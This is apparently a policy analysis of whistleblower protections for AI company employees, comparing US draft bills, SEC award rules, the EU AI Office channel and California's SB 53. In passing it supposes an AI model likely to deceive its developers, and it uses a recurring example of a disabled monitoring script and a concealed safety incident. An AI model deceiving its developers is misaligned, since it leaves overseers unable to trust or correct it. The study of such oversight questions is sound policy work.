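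The clearest conflict concerns information that companies share with CAISI under its general duties, which no federal or state government may use to regulate the activity it relates to. The rule makes sense for voluntary testing, because a company will show CAISI more if it does not fear a fine. But if the company had shown CAISI the log of the disabled script during a joint research project, it could argue that CAISI had to ignore the engineer's report of the same event. CAISI could reply that it was relying on her information, but it might then have to prove where it had learned each fact. Running the audit system is also one of the general duties, so a company could try the same argument against an audit report, although under the draft CAISI is clearly meant to refer audit findings for enforcement.

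The engineer may also hesitate to confide in an office whose staff work closely with her managers. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power, where the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave its regulatory role to the new NRC. Congress added the whistleblower section to the act in 1978.

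The parallel is inexact because writing voluntary standards is a milder form of promotion than building an industry. Congress could keep the model testers in CAISI and have a separate team with its own investigators receive the reports. That team could ask the testers a technical question without telling them who had raised it. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by giving reports to an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the office would still belong to the Commerce Department. Bullock doubts that the department would prioritize this work, because Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

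### The EU AI Office's channel

The European Union already has a whistleblower channel run by an AI regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened the online tool on November 24, 2025. People can report a suspected breach anonymously in any official EU language. Officials can ask questions and post updates through a secure inbox, so an engineer could explain a log she submitted and learn the outcome of her report while staying anonymous.

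The channel opened eight months before the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation, began to cover breaches of the AI Act as such on August 2, 2026. Until then, some people who used the channel would have had only its confidentiality to protect them. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on the same date. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

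The tool is for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but the act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee could therefore report many dangers as breaches, which would be harder under a US law that mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own plans. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the tool if her company offers its model in Europe, though EU law would probably not stop a US employer from firing her for it.

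The tool is evidence that an AI regulator can set up anonymous two-way contact. But the Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the tool has received or what the AI Office did with them, so it is too early to tell whether the reports lead to enforcement.

### Trade secrets and classified information

A useful report from inside an AI company will often contain trade secrets, such as test results or details of how the company trained a model. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields an employee from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so an engineer who reports a legal but reckless release could face a trade secrets lawsuit as well as dismissal.

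A whistleblower can reduce the risk by describing the log and saying where the company keeps it, instead of copying it. The regulator can then ask for the original. This works only if the regulator has the power to demand the log before the company deletes it, which CAISI would not have.

The draft protects companies' secrets from disclosure more clearly than it protects employees' reports. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but the draft exempts audit reports and the information that companies and research organizations share with CAISI under its general duties. An individual employee's report fits neither category, so CAISI would have to rely on the Act's general exemptions for trade secrets, personal privacy and confidential law enforcement sources to withhold it. Those may well be enough, but an employee deciding whether to report can't be sure, and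 Congress could easily add a specific exemption.

Reports that contain classified information are harder to handle. Some AI companies work for defense and intelligence agencies, and S. 2938 would have the Energy Department test frontier models under classified conditions. An engineer who typed classified test results into an ordinary web form could lose her security clearance or face prosecution. Section 113 would not protect her, because it covers only a "lawful act". She would be safest leaving the classified details out of her first message and asking to meet an official with the right clearance in a secure room. The draft's sections on reporting do not require CAISI to have such an official available.

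## Penalties for retaliation and payments for information

If a company fires an engineer for reporting a concern to the right office, a retaliation claim helps her only once she has settled or won, and by then her colleagues may have decided not to take the same risk. A regulator can have two powers that a whistleblower law without a regulator usually lacks. It can penalize a company for trying to silence its staff, even if no worker sues, and it can run an award program that pays informants a share of the penalties the government collects because of their information.

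US securities law both penalizes retaliation and pays for information. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 gave workers a legal claim against employers that retaliate. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 added a whistleblower office at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cash awards, and a basis for penalizing companies that obstruct reports.

### Sarbanes–Oxley and Dodd–Frank

Congress passed Sarbanes–Oxley to break a "corporate code of silence" that discouraged employees from reporting fraud even to their own managers, so the law protects internal reports. It passed Dodd–Frank's whistleblower provisions to bring information to one agency. The table follows the comparison in the Supreme Court's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018).

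| | Sarbanes–Oxley | Dodd–Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Protected person | An employee who reports to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor | Someone who has reported a securities violation to the SEC |
| First step | Complaint to the Labor Department; federal court if there is no final decision within 180 days | Lawsuit in federal court |
| Deadline | 180 days | Generally six years |
| Back pay | Actual loss, with interest | Twice the loss, with interest |
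| Award for information | None | 10% to 30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act combines Dodd–Frank's double back pay with Sarbanes–Oxley's complaint procedure and protection for internal reports. It has no equivalent of the SEC's whistleblower office.

### The rule against silencing employees

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 to carry out Dodd–Frank. Under the rule, no person may "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, with an exception for certain information about legal representation.

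The SEC's first case over a confidentiality agreement ended in 2015 with a $130,000 penalty for KBR, an engineering contractor. KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a page by the law firm that represented the whistleblower, says the case set a precedent. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC said it knew of nobody the statement had stopped from reporting, but it treated the wording alone as a violation.

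Later cases went beyond confidentiality agreements. The National Law Review describes a settlement with an employer that offered departing workers separation pay only if they attested that they had filed no complaint against it with a federal agency. The SEC has also applied the rule to customers. Another settlement covered by the National Law Review involved a broker-dealer and two investment advisers that had impeded their clients.

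The ban on waivers in Grassley's bill is weaker than a rule like 21F-17. Under the ban, a court would refuse to enforce a clause that forbids a worker to talk to a regulator, but the company could still give the clause to every new employee without penalty. Many employees would not know the clause was void, and they might need a lawyer to find out. A rule like 21F-17 lets the regulator read the standard contract and fine the company for using it before any worker has risked her job.

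The SEC's rule already applies to AI companies, including those whose shares are not publicly traded, because it covers any "person". In July 2024, whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities and to waive their right to an award. OpenAI had by then dropped its non-disparagement terms. The rule covers only communication about possible securities violations, so it does not help an engineer who wants to tell CAISI about a disabled monitoring script unless the company has also misled investors.

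The SEC can also penalize companies for retaliation. In 2014, it charged Paradigm Capital Management, a hedge fund adviser, with stripping its head trader of his responsibilities after he reported improper trades to the agency. Paradigm paid $2.2 million to settle that charge and others about the trades. The nuclear regulator has a similar power over its license holders. This can matter to a worker who has found another job and sees little point in suing, because the company may pay a penalty even if she never files a claim.

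Dodd–Frank does not expressly ban impeding reports, and critics have argued that the SEC exceeded its authority by adopting Rule 21F-17, which does. The National Law Review found one decision on the question, in which a federal court in New York rejected that argument. A new regulator might have a harder time defending a similar rule, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could avoid this weakness in an AI law by writing the ban into the statute.

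### How the SEC pays informants

To qualify for an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions over $1 million. Information is voluntary if the person provides it before investigators ask about the subject. By that standard, an AI company employee who waited for a subpoena under the AI Kill Switch Act would not qualify. Original information has to come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, so forwarding a news story would not count.

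The SEC then sets a percentage between 10 and 30. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the importance of the information, the informant's help to investigators, and reporting the problem inside the company first can all raise the award. A late report or a role in the wrongdoing can lower it. In fiscal year 2025, the agency cut eight awards for unreasonable delay and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

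The SEC pays the awards from a fund of sanctions it has collected, not directly from taxpayers' money. The fund held about $319 million at the end of that year, but each award depends on the money collected in the case. One informant in 2025 had identified witnesses and documents, helped staff prepare subpoenas and saved them a great deal of time, but received nothing at first because the SEC had not yet collected anything from the defendants.

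In fiscal year 2026, the latest with figures, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The average award was about $2.4 million, though a few large awards usually make up much of the total. A person's chances of receiving an award are clearly small, but dividing 65 by 26,000 gives only a rough estimate because awards often come years after the tip.

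SEC whistleblower awards vary widely from year to year. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, reports that they fell from about $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to WNN's *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Awards recovered later in the year, but Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, still sees signs that the agency has become less generous. Smoak's article appears on the website of a law firm that represents whistleblowers and therefore has an interest in larger awards. Still, a potential informant would have had good reason to find the program unpredictable.

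Future awards may fall again because there will be less money to share. The SEC obtained orders for about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with $17.9 billion the year before and at least $4.9 billion in each of the three years before that.

The volume of tips is also hard to interpret. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers see AI leading to a surge of tips, some of which may become strong cases. The total for 2026 was slightly lower than for 2025, but if those two people sent fewer tips, everyone else may have sent more.

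### An award for a hidden AI incident

None of the main proposals for overseeing frontier developers is known to include an award program, so the following calculation applies Dodd–Frank's percentages to the fines in the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a developer conceals a critical safety incident for 30 days after the reporting deadline. An engineer reports it to the government, a court imposes the maximum fine of $1 million a day, and the company pays.

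1. The fine is 30 × $1 million, or $30 million.
2. The minimum award is 10% of that, or $3 million.
3. The maximum award is 30%, or $9 million.

The SEC normally starts from the 30% maximum, but only if it expects the award to be $5 million or less. The engineer's maximum is above that limit, so officials would decide what percentage within the range to award her. If several people had reported the incident, they would share the award.

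A court could set a fine much lower than the maximum of $1 million a day. The next table shows how a lower fine would affect the award for the same 30 days.

| Fine per day | Total fine | Award |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $30 million | $3 million to $9 million |
| $200,000 | $6 million | $600,000 to $1.8 million, normally the maximum |
| $30,000 | $900,000 | None, because the total is below $1 million |

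A daily fine gives a whistleblower a reason to delay reporting. At the maximum rate, an engineer's potential award grows by $100,000 to $300,000 for every day she waits, while the danger continues. The SEC discourages such delay by reducing awards, but she could easily explain a few weeks' wait by saying she was checking her facts. An AI award program could base her share on the penalty accrued up to the day she knew enough to report, plus penalties for any further violations investigators uncovered. That would remove most of the gain from waiting, although officials would have to determine when she knew enough.

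Because of the $5 million limit, waiting slightly longer could even reduce the engineer's award. After 16 days at the maximum fine, she could normally expect 30% of $16 million, or $4.8 million. After 17 days, 30% would be $5.1 million, so the presumption would no longer apply and she could receive as little as $1.7 million. Few people would time a report around this, but a new program need not copy the cutoff.

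### Digital Realty and the risk of naming one agency

Dodd–Frank's stronger retaliation remedy covers only people who have reported to the SEC, and Paul Somers lost his case because he had not. Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a company that owns data centers. He said that it fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He missed the 180-day deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes–Oxley, so he sued under Dodd–Frank, which gave him six years.

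The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in 2018. Dodd–Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information "to the Commission", and the Court held that this definition applies to the retaliation remedy as well as the awards. The SEC's rule had protected people who reported only to their managers, but the justices gave it no weight because they considered the statute clear.

An AI law could repeat this problem if Congress copied the definition and put CAISI's name in it. The engineer who found the disabled monitoring script would have no claim if the company fired her after she had told only her manager. She would have a claim if she had contacted CAISI before she was fired, but not if she had contacted the wrong agency instead. Choosing the wrong agency would be easier in AI than in finance, because the proposals of 2025 and 2026 give roles to the Commerce Department, the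 Energy Department, Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

Somers and the government argued that his employer's conduct would have been just as bad if he had also contacted the SEC. The Court replied that Congress could sensibly reserve its better remedy for people who report to the SEC, as the program was designed to encourage. It also noted that employees can report both to their company and to the SEC. The government had told the Court that about 80% of people who received awards in 2016 had first raised the matter inside the company. But that figure covers only successful informants, and someone whose company fires her after she first raises a concern may never report to the SEC.

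The condition can also affect where people report first. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018), an analysis for Congress, reports that business groups favor the narrow definition because it means fewer lawsuits, but some commentators expect it to send employees straight to the regulator. That could be bad for AI safety, because a manager who hears about a disabled script can have it running again within minutes, while a federal office may take weeks to understand the message.

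Congress avoided the problem in Dodd–Frank's section on consumer finance, which protects employees who report to their employer, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau or any other government authority. Section 113 of the Great American AI Act draft and Grassley's bill take the same approach. If Congress later adds awards to either one, it could require a report to the regulator only for awards and leave the retaliation clause unchanged.

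### Evidence from corporate fraud

Several studies of whistleblowing bear on whether these powers would work for AI, although all of them deal with financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. This supports the idea that a regulator and outside auditors will miss problems that staff can see.

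The study also offers some of the best evidence for awards. The False Claims Act pays people who expose fraud against the government, and health-care workers have a better chance of a reward than most because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but 14% in other industries, and the researchers found no sign that the money led to more frivolous suits. The comparison is imperfect because staff may recognize a false medical bill more easily than false accounts. Applying the findings to AI is harder still, since employees may disagree about whether a problem exists. The sample also excludes undetected frauds, so it cannot establish what share of all wrongdoing employees would reveal.

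In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties for speaking up. The figure is based on the employees' own claims and doesn't cover people who stayed anonymous or silent.

A whistleblower seems to strengthen a case once a regulator has opened it. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) matched government records of employees' allegations with federal enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012. Cases with a whistleblower started sooner and ended with larger penalties and longer prison sentences. An early version of the paper estimated the differences at about $93 million in company penalties, $56 million in penalties for individuals and 27 months in prison.

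The evidence that the whistleblowers caused these differences is weaker. The researchers adjusted for features of the company and the misconduct, but employees may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. For AI, the study suggests that an insider can help investigators who already have rules to enforce and the means to collect evidence. It does not show what a report would achieve at CAISI, which would have no subpoena power or inspectors under the June draft.

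*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that companies behave better under such a program. Some states already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, including fraud that hurt its pension fund. Companies whose shares those funds owned therefore faced a similar threat before 2010, so Dodd–Frank changed less for them. Berger and Lee used these companies as a comparison group and estimated that the new program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at other companies by 12% to 22%.

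The estimate depends on the two groups being otherwise alike and on an indirect measure of fraud, since nobody can count undetected frauds. It also covers awards and stronger retaliation protection together, so Congress can't tell from it which of them had the effect. An AI developer might respond similarly to the risk that someone will expose a false safety report. But many AI accidents start with a mistake or with a risk that managers sincerely thought acceptable, and the prospect of a whistleblower does much less to prevent those.

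Retaliation claims on their own have a worse record. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly 2007) examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes–Oxley. Labor Department investigators ruled for the worker in 3.6% of cases, and workers who appealed to an administrative judge won 6.5% of the time. Many claims failed before anyone asked why the company had dismissed the worker, because she had missed the deadline, worked for a subsidiary that the law did not clearly cover, or reported something outside the law's list of subjects.

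These rates exclude settlements, in which some workers presumably received money. They also predate Dodd–Frank, which extended the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days, confirmed that many subsidiaries are covered and allowed jury trials. In 2024, the Supreme Court also held that a Sarbanes–Oxley claimant does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. The study therefore cannot predict how many AI workers would win today. Still, it is the most directly useful of the four for drafting an AI law, because new whistleblower statutes are often unclear in the same ways about who is covered and when they must file. The deadline in Grassley's bill, for example, may be 90 days.

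### Should an AI law pay informants?

Grassley's bill, the main remedy in section 113, and the bills without a whistleblower clause offer no awards. It is unconfirmed whether Senator Blackburn's draft or the bill that Senate leaders were negotiating in September would pay informants. The closest federal proposal is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. It follows the securities model and would pay people who report export control violations, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips. It would apply to chip sales rather than to the safety of a developer's models.

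Money could matter more at AI companies than in most industries because their employees have so much to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity at stake. A retaliation claim might restore a worker's shares after years in court, but it would not compensate her if other AI companies quietly declined to hire her. A $3 million award might, and it could also pay for a lawyer, since lawyers often take such cases for a share of the award. That arrangement gives lawyers a reason to turn away weak cases, which leaves the regulator with fewer tips to review. The SEC accepts anonymous tips from people who want an award, provided they use a lawyer.

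Awards can work for safety as well as fraud. Congress created a program for vehicle safety in 2015, and in 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration paid more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. The award was 30% of the cash the government had collected, the maximum allowed. But the engines had a physical defect, and the law set a clear duty to recall them. An engineer who thinks an AI model is likely to deceive its developers may have no comparable rule to cite.

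The main problem with paying whistleblowers a share of penalties is that the most valuable reports about AI might earn no award. A report might persuade a company or a regulator to delay a dangerous release, but if nobody had broken a rule, there would be no fine to share. An engineer could receive $9 million for exposing an incident that the company had hidden for a month, but nothing for preventing the incident.

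A regulator as small as CAISI might also struggle with the volume of tips. Even a hundredth of what the SEC receives would mean sorting about 260 tips, some of them technical and some written by people who have never worked at an AI company. The SEC can ban people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it banned five in fiscal 2025, but a few senders can still create a lot of work, as the two people who sent 12,000 tips did. Limiting awards to current and former workers would reduce the number of tips, but it would also exclude outside researchers who find a danger by testing a public model.

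Some managers would worry that awards encourage employees to look for violations to report for money. At a company that expects staff to write candidly about a model's failures, managers might respond by letting fewer people see test results, which would weaken safety work. The studies of corporate fraud do not test for this effect. The risk seems greatest if almost any technical mistake could lead to a fine, so an award program would fit better with clear duties, such as reporting a known incident, than with a broad duty of care.

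Congress could also let the regulator pay a fixed amount, perhaps up to $500,000, for information that leads it to restrict or delay a model even though the company has broken no rule. The money could come from penalties in other cases. Officials would have to judge how serious a danger was even though it never caused harm, and companies would probably object that the payments reward alarmism. Some engineers would still consider $500,000 too little compensation for the end of a career, but they could qualify before an accident happened.

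## State protections, federal preemption and expiry dates

A combined federal bill can also leave some workers with less protection than they have now. The Great American AI Act draft would displace certain state laws, and several of the federal rules replacing them would expire after three years. This matters most in California because, as Bullock notes, most employees of the leading developers live there.

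### The state clauses

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to fix it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the federal draft does. It would protect an engineer who warned that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but probably not the engineer who found the coding error in the water-plant software.

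Only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents qualify. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities would be covered, but a contractor on the same team would not, and an engineer from another team who happened to find a problem might not be.

Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both state laws go further than the federal draft by requiring developers to give covered employees clear notice of their rights and to offer a reasonable internal process for disclosing information anonymously. In California, that process includes monthly updates to the person who made the report.

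The notice requirement would have helped Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher who told the Senate in 2024 that she had to teach herself when whistleblowing was allowed. The internal process gives the company a chance to fix a problem quickly, and a nervous employee can try it before contacting the government. But the company runs the process, and an employee whose report describes a log that only four people can open has little anonymity.

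The Future of Privacy Forum does not list a whistleblower clause in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Whether legislators dropped one during negotiations is unconfirmed, so the act is not good evidence that sponsors trade such clauses away. New York also had less need for one than most states, because its general whistleblower law already covers reports of some dangers even when no rule has been broken.

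Utah is a clearer example of a whistleblower clause that failed along with a larger bill. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, combined public safety plans and incident reports with a right for whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. The reported part of the letter contains no objection to the whistleblower provision. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Fiefia plans to reintroduce the legislation in the coming session.

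### What section 121 would displace

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from adopting, keeping in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

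States could still regulate the deployment and use of AI. Generally applicable laws, which do not single out AI, would remain in force, and common-law claims such as product liability would still be available.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan lists California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as a law the draft would preempt. It separately lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* points out that the draft itself makes no such distinction. In practice, federalizing a law would mean replacing it with a federal version that state attorneys general could help enforce.

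The federal version is close to the state ones on incident reports and safety frameworks, but not on whistleblower protections. Section 113 has no notice requirement or anonymous internal process and, as Bullock reads it, protects only reports of violations. A California employee's protection would therefore depend on whether section 121 displaces SB 53's whistleblower clause along with the rest of the act.

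### Is a whistleblower clause a rule about development?

The draft's text gives California a good argument that its clause would survive preemption. All the draft's examples of development are technical decisions, and firing an engineer is not a technical decision about a model. A company could obey the clause without changing how it trains or tests its models. California also put the clause in its Labor Code, apart from the transparency duties, which makes it easier for a court to consider the two separately.

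A company could reply that the clause applies only to frontier developers, meaning companies that train frontier models. That makes it hard to call the clause a general labor law. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, expects that a court would not treat SB 53 as generally applicable, because it imposes new requirements specifically on AI companies. Trahan's office says that labor and workplace protections would survive, but it gives them as examples of laws that "apply generally". It also says that federalizing the three state acts would create federal standards for whistleblower protection, which suggests it expects section 113 to replace the state clauses.

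Even without the exemption for general laws, the clause would be preempted only if it "specifically regulate[d]" development, a phrase that no existing preemption statute uses. Bullock thinks courts would probably consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. The ban formally covered sales, but in practice it regulated slaughterhouses in a way that federal law did not let states do.

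The same test seems to favor SB 53's whistleblower clause. The pork ban effectively forced slaughterhouses to change how they handled pigs, whereas an AI company can keep its training methods and not punish the engineer who criticizes them. The company's strongest counterargument is that the clause helps California enforce its development rules by protecting employees who report violations. That argument is weaker for reports of danger, which do not depend on those rules.

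The clause would therefore probably survive, but it would cover fewer reports. If section 121 displaced SB 53's transparency duties, employees would have no new violations of those duties to report. The clause would then mainly protect reports of catastrophic risk.

Even a weak preemption defense could hurt a worker, because she would have to pay a lawyer to answer it before a court considered why the company fired her. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the tech industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the three-year freeze in court. Their warning was about state AI measures in general, but it also applies to whistleblower protections. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that preserves state laws protecting workers who report AI risks.

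### What a California worker would gain and lose

The table compares SB 53's clause with section 113. California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report violations of law, would remain in force either way.

| | SB 53 | Section 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| Employers | Frontier developers | Any employer, according to Fisher Phillips |
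| Dangers that break no law | Protected if they result from a catastrophic risk | Probably not protected |
| Notice of rights | Required | Not required |
| Anonymous internal process | Required | Not required |

If SB 53's clause survives, a California worker can use both the state and federal protections and loses little. Otherwise, the effect depends on her job and what she has seen.

A contractor who tests models for a developer in San Francisco would gain the most from section 113. SB 53 does not cover her, but section 113 would protect her if she reported that the company had hidden a critical safety incident. She could claim double back pay. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* adds that no contract, including an arbitration agreement, could waive these rights.

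An employee on the company's safety team could lose significant legal protections. Suppose she believes that a planned release would help terrorists make a biological weapon, but the company has published an honest report and fully complied with its vague safety framework. SB 53 protects her if she warns the state attorney general. Section 113 probably would not, because the company has broken no federal law. She would also lose her right to an anonymous internal reporting process, though her employer might choose to keep the process in place.

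Bullock argues that section 113 adds little because state law already protects people who report violations. That is somewhat too harsh, given what the contractor would gain and the larger remedies. But he is right that the section adds little for the safety employee, whose report may be more valuable because no compliance audit would reveal a danger that the rules allow.

The FRONTIER Act poses less of a threat to the state clauses, even though it has no whistleblower clause. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), its section 9(b) would keep states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas of risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. An anti-retaliation rule fits none of these well, although a company might argue that a mandatory internal channel for safety concerns is a form of incident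 reporting.

Trahan has since proposed to weaken the preemption further. She released a summary on November 19, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast reports that her proposal would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", which preserves state laws that are more protective than the federal one. If the federal law still had no whistleblower clause, any state clause would be more protective on that subject, but a court could instead compare each state act with the federal one as a whole.

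### When the federal rules expire

Sections 111 and 112 of the June draft, which cover developers' duties and audits, would expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call reports that CAISI's authorities would end at the same time. Neither DLA Piper nor ArentFox Schiff mentions an end date for section 113, the whistleblower clause, so it would apparently outlast most of the rules it supports.

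Suppose the draft became law on July 1, 2027, and Congress let the temporary sections lapse on July 1, 2030. Three engineers at the same company could then be in very different positions:

- The first reported a hidden incident in May 2030, and the company fired her in June. She could still sue. Even if section 113 had expired too, federal law normally preserves a liability that arose before a temporary statute ended.
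- The second made the same report in May, but the company waited until August to fire him. Section 113 would still forbid this, because he had reported a violation of a rule that was then in force. If section 113 had expired with the rest, he might have no federal claim.
- The third discovered in September that the company had concealed an incident in August. The federal duty to report incidents no longer existed, so she would have no violation of it to report. Section 113 would protect her only if the company had broken some other federal law related to AI, for instance by defrauding investors.

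State law might help the third engineer, because section 121 would lapse at the same time. A preempted state law usually remains law and becomes enforceable again when the preemption ends. But California might have repealed parts of SB 53 by then. A company could also argue that the state had to pass the act again, because section 121 forbids states to keep such laws "in effect".

Congress could also renew the preemption without renewing the federal duties, perhaps because the industry lobbied harder for the preemption. Employees would then have neither state nor federal rules to cite. To prevent this, the draft could make the preemption end automatically whenever the federal duties do.

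Trahan's office says an expiry date would force Congress to return to the subject as the technology changes, and S. 2938 would end its testing program after seven years. But renewal can fail because of an unrelated dispute. Roll Call reports that objections to the cybersecurity agency at Homeland Security helped hold up long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats without antitrust liability. An employee deciding whether to risk her career in the third year of an AI law would have to guess whether Congress would renew it.

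### When the money runs out

Congress can also disable an oversight body by not funding it, without repealing any law. The draft authorizes money for CAISI only from 2027 to 2029, and a separate appropriations law would still have to provide that money. CAISI could collect fees from auditors and large developers, which might keep the audit system running for a while.

Losing that money would not take away a worker's legal claim, because CAISI does not decide retaliation cases. An engineer fired for reporting a disabled monitoring script to CAISI could still win her job back even if the office had no staff left to read her report, but the danger she reported would remain. She might do better to write to a congressional committee, which section 113 also allows.

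Cuts elsewhere could affect a whistleblower's claim itself. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' whistleblower appeals, lacked enough members to issue final decisions from January 2017 to March 2022. Employees' rights did not change, but some waited years for a result. Grassley's bill limits this risk by letting a worker take a stalled case to federal court.

### When a court strikes down part of the law

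Companies could challenge a large AI statute in several ways. They might argue, for example, that a duty to publish a safety framework violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. If a court agreed, it would have to decide whether the rest of the law could stand. A severability clause instructs courts to keep the remaining provisions when they strike one down.

Courts often strike out an invalid provision and keep the rest of a law even without a severability clause. Sarbanes–Oxley had no such clause when the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the act gave members of the accounting board it created too much protection from removal. The Court struck out the removal rules and left the rest in force, including the whistleblower section. Still, a severability clause has no drawback for the sponsors and would spare workers some uncertainty while a case is pending.

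Severability would preserve section 113 but not the duties it depends on. If a court struck down the requirement to publish transparency reports, an engineer who revealed that her company had lied in a voluntary report might no longer be reporting a violation. A clause that also protects employees who report serious danger would lose much less of its coverage. The same ruling could also leave state transparency rules preempted with no federal rule to replace them, unless Congress specified that neither provision survives without the other.

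The whistleblower clause also needs its own start date. The draft gives large developers a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, and CAISI 180 days to open its reporting channel. If the clause took effect on enactment, it would protect an employee who reported an existing AI violation to Congress or law enforcement while the rest of the system was still being built. If it had to wait for CAISI's regulations, a company could delay the protection by challenging them in court.

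## A separate law or part of a regulator's powers

Congress can protect AI whistleblowers in a separate law, in the act that creates an AI regulator, or in both. Rep. Jay Obernolte has backed both routes. He and Rep. Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which forbids retaliation in section 113, and Legal 500 names him as a co-sponsor of Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The texts also overlap. According to DLA Piper, the draft takes provisions on whistleblower protection and other subjects from earlier bipartisan bills.

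Sponsors still have to decide which text to push first, because they get few chances at a vote.

### Who supports which design

Grassley's main argument for a separate bill is speed. A few weeks after introducing it, he said it would bring transparency and accountability to the AI sector "before it's too late" (quoted in Schweller, 2025, in *Senator*). *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a press release from his office, adds that AI companies' alleged severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage workers from contacting the federal government, including Congress. A law could address both problems before any AI regulator exists.

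Whistleblower organizations support the separate bill. The announcement on Capitol Releases lists six endorsers, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, called the bill's introduction "a turning point". Later, 22 groups wrote in support to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee has jurisdiction over the bill. The Center for AI Policy, another of the original six endorsers, had included whistleblower protection in its own licensing bill in 2024. Its endorsement suggests that a group can support a licensing regime and also want workers to be protected before one exists.

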